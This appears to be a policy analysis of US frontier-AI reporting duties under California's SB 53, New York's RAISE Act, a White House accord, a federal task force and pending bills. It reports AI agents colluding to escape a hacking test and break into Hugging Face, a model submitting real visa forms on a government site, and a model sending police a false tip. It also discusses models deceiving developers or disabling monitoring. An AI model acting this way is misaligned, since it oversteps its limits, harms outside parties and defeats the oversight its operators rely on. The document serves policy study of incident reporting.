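A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

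The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable.

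When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, though it doesn't have to hire any. Both laws count giving outsiders access to a model as a release, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could therefore give a model to CAISI for testing without having to publish the summaries, but it would probably have to publish them if it gave the model to banks and power companies for their own defense.

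Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### What goes to the states in confidence

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Office that receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services |
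| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
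| Registration | None | Required of large developers |
| Maximum penalty in a suit by the attorney general | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The internal-use summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that the developer has made. Like Biden's interim red-team requirement, they depend on what the developer chose to test. The state laws go a little further because the published framework must explain how the developer assesses these risks, and a developer that then skips those assessments breaks the law. But neither statute requires the developer to name the model in a summary or state how much computation it used for training.

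The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

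If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's best model, the developer would probably not have to report it to either state, because nobody would have been hurt. Biden's order did not specifically require developers to report theft either, but it did require them to report who possessed the weights.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the fourth category is to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with safeguards turned off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the fourth category, on deception, could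 apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not excuse it from reporting. But a company could also defend not reporting such an incident, because escaping from isolation does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years and whenever a model changes owner. Under the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, the statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but not its models or training runs. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, on top of its share of the office's costs.

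The bill lets DIGIT set the contents of the disclosure statement and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to use that power to require advance notice of training runs, though developers could object that the legislature intended a more modest addition.

### Filings and enforcement so far

California's law has been in force for 11 months, but the public can see only part of how it works because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, using anonymized and combined information. Because there are so few developers, the office may have to omit many details to keep them anonymous.

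In September, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). No one can have broken the act's reporting duties yet, and DIGIT's first public report is not due until 2028.

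The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and many of the companies concerned bring in far more. Being sued for misleading the public about catastrophic risk would probably hurt them more than the fine.

### How the filings compare with the federal reports

| What section 4.2 required | Nearest equivalent in the two state laws |
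|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | None |
| Who owns and possesses the weights | New York's list of the developer's owners, with nothing on where copies are |
| How the company protects training and weights | A published description of its practices, which it may redact |
| Results of red-team tests | Published summaries at release, and confidential summaries for internal use |
| Location and power of large clusters | None |

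The state laws also require incident reports, which section 4.2 did not expressly do. Their biggest omission is that they don't require advance notice of training runs. For the run that starts on 10 August, BIS's proposed rule would have required a notice on 15 April. State law first requires the company to publish a document describing the model on 15 December, eight months later, when trusted partners get access. A quarterly summary might mention the model a few weeks sooner if the company started using it internally in November.

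Federal officials can read whatever developers publish, but they depend on the states for confidential material, and the states don't have to share it. California's emergency office and attorney general may send incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They may also pass on reports from employees. But the sharing clause does not mention internal-use summaries, and another clause lets only staff with a specific need to know see them. It is therefore doubtful that California can forward these summaries, which are its best information about unreleased models.

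New York's law allows broader sharing. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets DIGIT send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which presumably includes federal ones. It exempts forwarded reports from New York's public records law, but a federal agency would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions to keep them private. Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

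California also protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling a federal authority about a violation of SB 53 or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

The state laws could also make a future federal demand under section 705 easier. Developers now have to write internal-use summaries and keep unredacted copies of what they publish, so BIS could ask for documents that already exist.

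### Accepting a federal report in place of a state one

Both legislatures planned for a federal rule on reporting incidents. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard meets its state reporting duty by following it, and breaks state law if it doesn't.

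New York still requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time they submit them to the federal government. California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office could end up with less information than it has now.

The June 2026 review would be a poor candidate for designation, because it appears to concern access to models rather than incidents.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that these clauses may also help the laws withstand legal challenges. Even when Congress has not expressly overridden state law, judges can find that it did so by implication, for instance because a company cannot comply with both sets of rules. That is harder to argue if complying with the federal rule also satisfies the state law. The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reports, while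 those in a similar Illinois law also cover safety frameworks and the independent audits it requires.

### Executive Order 14365 and the attempt to displace state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. It also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the commission adopted one, developers could again have to report to the federal government, but it is unclear whether the commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, has power over AI developers.

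The order did not cancel any state law, because a president's instructions to his own officials cannot override one. Federal statutes can, and so can agency regulations that a statute authorizes. Trump could revoke Biden's reporting requirement himself, but he needs Congress or a court to end California's.

No federal proposal to block state AI laws had become law by early December 2026. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on these laws in 2025 and dropped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in March 2026 the White House asked for a light-touch national law that would displace existing and future state ones. A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal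 AI Regulatory Standard*).

The best-known court dispute is about Colorado. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treated it as the test case. Colorado's original 2024 law covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might not settle whether a state can require safety reports from frontier developers.

The threat does not seem to have discouraged legislators much. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

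### One national rule or many state ones

A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", and that the most restrictive states should not set policy for the country. California and New York both use the 10^26 threshold and define the harms in similar terms. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that a second law about the same risks therefore adds friction without making policy more coherent.

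The extra work for these two states looks modest, since a developer can write one framework for both and send every incident report within 72 hours. The objection gets stronger as more states join in, since Illinois already requires audits that California and New York do not. Another practical argument for a national rule is that California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator cannot run classified weapons tests or question foreign intelligence sources, so the most sensitive reports are going to officials who can do relatively little with them.

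Hochul and Newsom answer that they had to act because Washington had not. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom justified California's role partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The timing supports them, since both laws came after the revocation and no federal statute had replaced Biden's reporting duty. CSIS adds that states have been useful test beds. The most burdensome proposals failed, while laws that matched leading companies' existing practices closely have passed, and Congress could copy what worked.

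California and New York have replaced only part of the lost federal reporting. They do not require developers to report training plans or computing clusters, but a national law could. If Congress barred state laws without creating a federal duty to report, federal officials would also lose the filings that the two states are now allowed to send them.

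## Federal incident reports and proposals for a new reporting duty

In October 2026, almost 21 months after the revocation, federal officials again told AI developers to report to the government, this time about incidents rather than training runs. They wanted reports of models that escape from a test or attack someone else's computers, and of hackers who break into a developer's systems. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts. They often did so weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out.

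California officials said the Hugging Face incident, the best-known case, fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer formerly called xAI. The accord's name uses the new official terminology that Trump ordered the same day (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

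Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter system later.

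Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Microsoft has a voluntary testing agreement with the Commerce Department, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in the department's testing announcements. An official trying to survey the whole industry would have to combine the two programs, and neither includes Amazon.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

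| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

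Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding" but thought the meeting added weight to it. The dates make a broken promise easier to spot, but none of the five commitments commits a company to telling the government anything it doesn't announce publicly. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no date by which to finish. A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and the government might never see what the auditor found.

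### The task force under Jay Clayton

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which ran the 2024 survey and the voluntary tests.

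The wider membership includes the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. If the 120 days run from that meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

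### The visa applications

The task force's first case came from Anthropic, which disclosed in October that a model had gone beyond its instructions during a test. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August.

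The State Department did not process any of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, so the direct harm was slight. But the model had done something on a live government website that its operators had not told it to do, and it did so again three months later. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions.

In one of those, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring faster notice after discovery would have shortened the delay by only a few days. To avoid the rest, Anthropic would have needed to monitor its tests better.

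The task force responded by warning the whole industry that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### What companies are told to report, to whom and how fast

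The task force assigned Michael to design the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. By the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for these reports, which developers would also use to share cybersecurity information.

A more detailed document appeared on 16 October, the day after the first meeting. NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate advanced AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the three agencies distinguish between two kinds of event:

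- In a cybersecurity incident, information or a computer system is the target.
- In a "super intelligence control incident", the AI system is the source of the problem. An agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator had set on the task or the means of human oversight.

A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

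The task force's demand and the agencies' practices therefore cover overlapping but different events:

| Event | Under the agencies' practices | Under the task force's demand |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test and submits a form on a live website | Control incident | Covered |
| An agent tries to do so, but a safeguard stops it | Probably a near-miss | Unclear |
| A user tricks a model into helping with a hack | Not a control incident | Covered, as a jailbreak |
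| A hacker copies a developer's model weights | Cybersecurity incident | Covered, as a breach |

The last row improves on the state laws in California and New York, which would probably not require a developer to report stolen weights unless someone was hurt. Reports of near-misses are also useful because serious accidents are rare, so officials who count only accidents will wait a long time to see a pattern. If a safeguard stops 95 of every 100 escape attempts, reporting near-misses as well gives officials about 20 times as many cases to study and shows them which safeguards stopped the attempts.

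Companies can report control incidents and near-misses to any of the three agencies through channels the practices describe. They should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A developer that did all this would give officials a far better account than a short email would.

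The deadline is much vaguer, because "immediately" could mean immediately after the event, after an employee notices it, or after the company works out what happened. The state laws avoid this by setting a number of hours or days and specifying when the count begins. Michael's standards will need to do the same if officials want to be able to call a report late.

### Whether developers have to obey

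Nothing known about the demand creates a legal duty, despite its use of the word "must". *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. The task force is not known to have cited the Defense Production Act, as Biden had, or any other statute, and it named no penalty. Its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg. The agencies describe their own practices as voluntary.

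A developer that ignores the demand and stays silent about an incident breaks no known federal rule. "Morally binding" is a fair description of the accord too, since it contains nothing a court could enforce.

Companies still have legal reasons to be truthful. Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact to a federal agency is a crime, even if the statement is voluntary. The FTC can also sue companies for deceiving consumers. It could bring a case under existing law if a developer falsely advertised that it had hired an external safety auditor under the accord.

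The FTC has a power similar to section 705. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business. On 25 January 2024, the day before BIS issued its survey, the FTC sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, asking about AI investments and partnerships. The government could make the October demand binding by having the FTC send similar orders about incidents or having BIS send a new survey. The duty to report would then come from the order or survey, not from the task force's warning.

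Developers also face informal pressure. Commerce took Anthropic's best models off the market in June with an export-control letter, and a developer may reasonably worry about what officials would do if they discovered an incident it had hidden. That worry probably explains more of the companies' cooperation than the accord does. The pressure is also unpredictable, because no published text specifies which failures officials would punish or how severely.

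### From threats to legal protection

In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) describes how the administration was stressing legal liability in October as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects fights over who should pay. Liability complicates incident reporting because, as Hoefer observes, a candid report shows what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

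By 12 November the task force was considering how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson quoted by Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents.

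The Reuters account is safer to rely on, and under it the developers themselves might get no protection. Even under Emergent's version, the protection would be partial, because advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or stop an injured person from suing and asking the court for the company's report.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives some legal protection to companies that share information about digital threats. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance. The act is due to expire in December 2026. Congress wrote it with outside attackers in mind, so it suits a report about a hacker better than one about a developer's own model.

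Without a penalty for failing to report an incident, a developer has to weigh the consequences of reporting it against the chance that someone else will find out. That chance is fairly high when an agent breaks into another company, because the victim may notice. It is close to zero when an agent disables its monitoring inside the developer's own network and nobody outside is affected. The agencies count both as control incidents, but they are much more likely to hear about the break-in. GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. Mandatory reporting would help, but officials would also need a way to detect what companies leave out. GovAI wants independent investigations of incidents, which neither the accord nor the EU's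 rules require.

### What incident reports tell officials about development

An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. For the training run that starts on 10 August, BIS's proposed rule would have required a notice on 15 April. Under the October demand, the developer would have nothing to report on that date, or ever if the run and the tests went smoothly. Officials would learn nothing about the size of the run, the cluster or how the weights were protected.

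However, incident reports can reveal models that the June 2026 pre-release review may miss, because that review starts from a planned release, while the agencies' practices apply during training and evaluation. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model. Officials would learn from a full report on such an incident that the model existed, what it could do and how well its developer had contained it, perhaps months before any release. A written answer to a BIS questionnaire might have been less informative about containment, since a company can sincerely describe a safeguard that turns out not to work.

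### A proposal to disclose how AI builds AI

Other proposals would restore reporting on development itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published one in October. Its framework would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework has no legal force, and the government would need a new statute or an existing power such as section 705 to make it compulsory.

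Biden's 2023 list did not include the subject. BIS could have added it to the quarterly questions, but the proposed rule did not require it. Since then, developers have come to rely on their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training material, which weakens any threshold based on computing power.

Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could then be matched in a year with about 3.3 × 10^25. If AI models doing research doubled the pace of discovery, two years of improvement would fit into one, and the same ability would need only a ninth of the computation, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is far below the old threshold, so a company would not have to report the model under a rule that counted only operations. If companies also reported how much research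 their models were doing, officials would at least have some warning that the threshold was going out of date faster than expected.

Such a report would be harder to write than a BIS notification, though. A company knows how many operations it has planned, but it has no agreed way to measure how much of a discovery came from a model rather than the engineer who supervised it. Officials therefore could not compare companies' answers, which was also the weakness of the red-team results in the 2024 survey.

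### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that as of 4 December none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of models. They differ in how much the regulator would see and when:

| Proposal | Main way the government would get information | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
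|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations of frontier models | New regulator in Commerce | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations, and review of an advanced model before its developer may release it | New regulator in Commerce | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations, with government evaluators working inside AI companies | New regulator in Commerce | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
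| BIS's 2024 proposal | Quarterly notices of training runs above 10^26 operations and of large clusters, followed by detailed questions | BIS, also in Commerce | Never final, probably dormant |

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that the Hugging Face incident prompted him.

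Evaluations can't begin until there is a model to test, so they would not replace BIS's early notice on their own. Neither would the approval in the MONITOR Act. For the run that starts on 10 August, a regulator that relied on applications for release might not hear of the model until November, after training had ended. The application would still have a great advantage over the voluntary review, because a developer that refused to answer questions could not lawfully release its model.

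Evaluators inside the company could learn much more. Bank regulators already keep examiners at the largest American banks, where they can read internal documents and question staff without waiting for a quarterly filing. An evaluator with similar access to an AI developer might hear about the August run in March, when the company decided on it, rather than through BIS's notice of 15 April. Such access would also expose more trade secrets than any questionnaire, and it would require people who understand frontier models and are willing to work for the government. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the draft in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

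BIS's proposal was more modest than these bills because it would have required only written reports and given nobody a veto. It was also easier to abandon than a statutory duty, which would last until Congress changed it.

All three bills have little time left to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Reuters reported in November that Democrats were planning many AI bills for when they take control of Congress. Trump could veto them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The task force's report, due around 12 February, should give an early indication of whether he would accept a reporting duty set by law.
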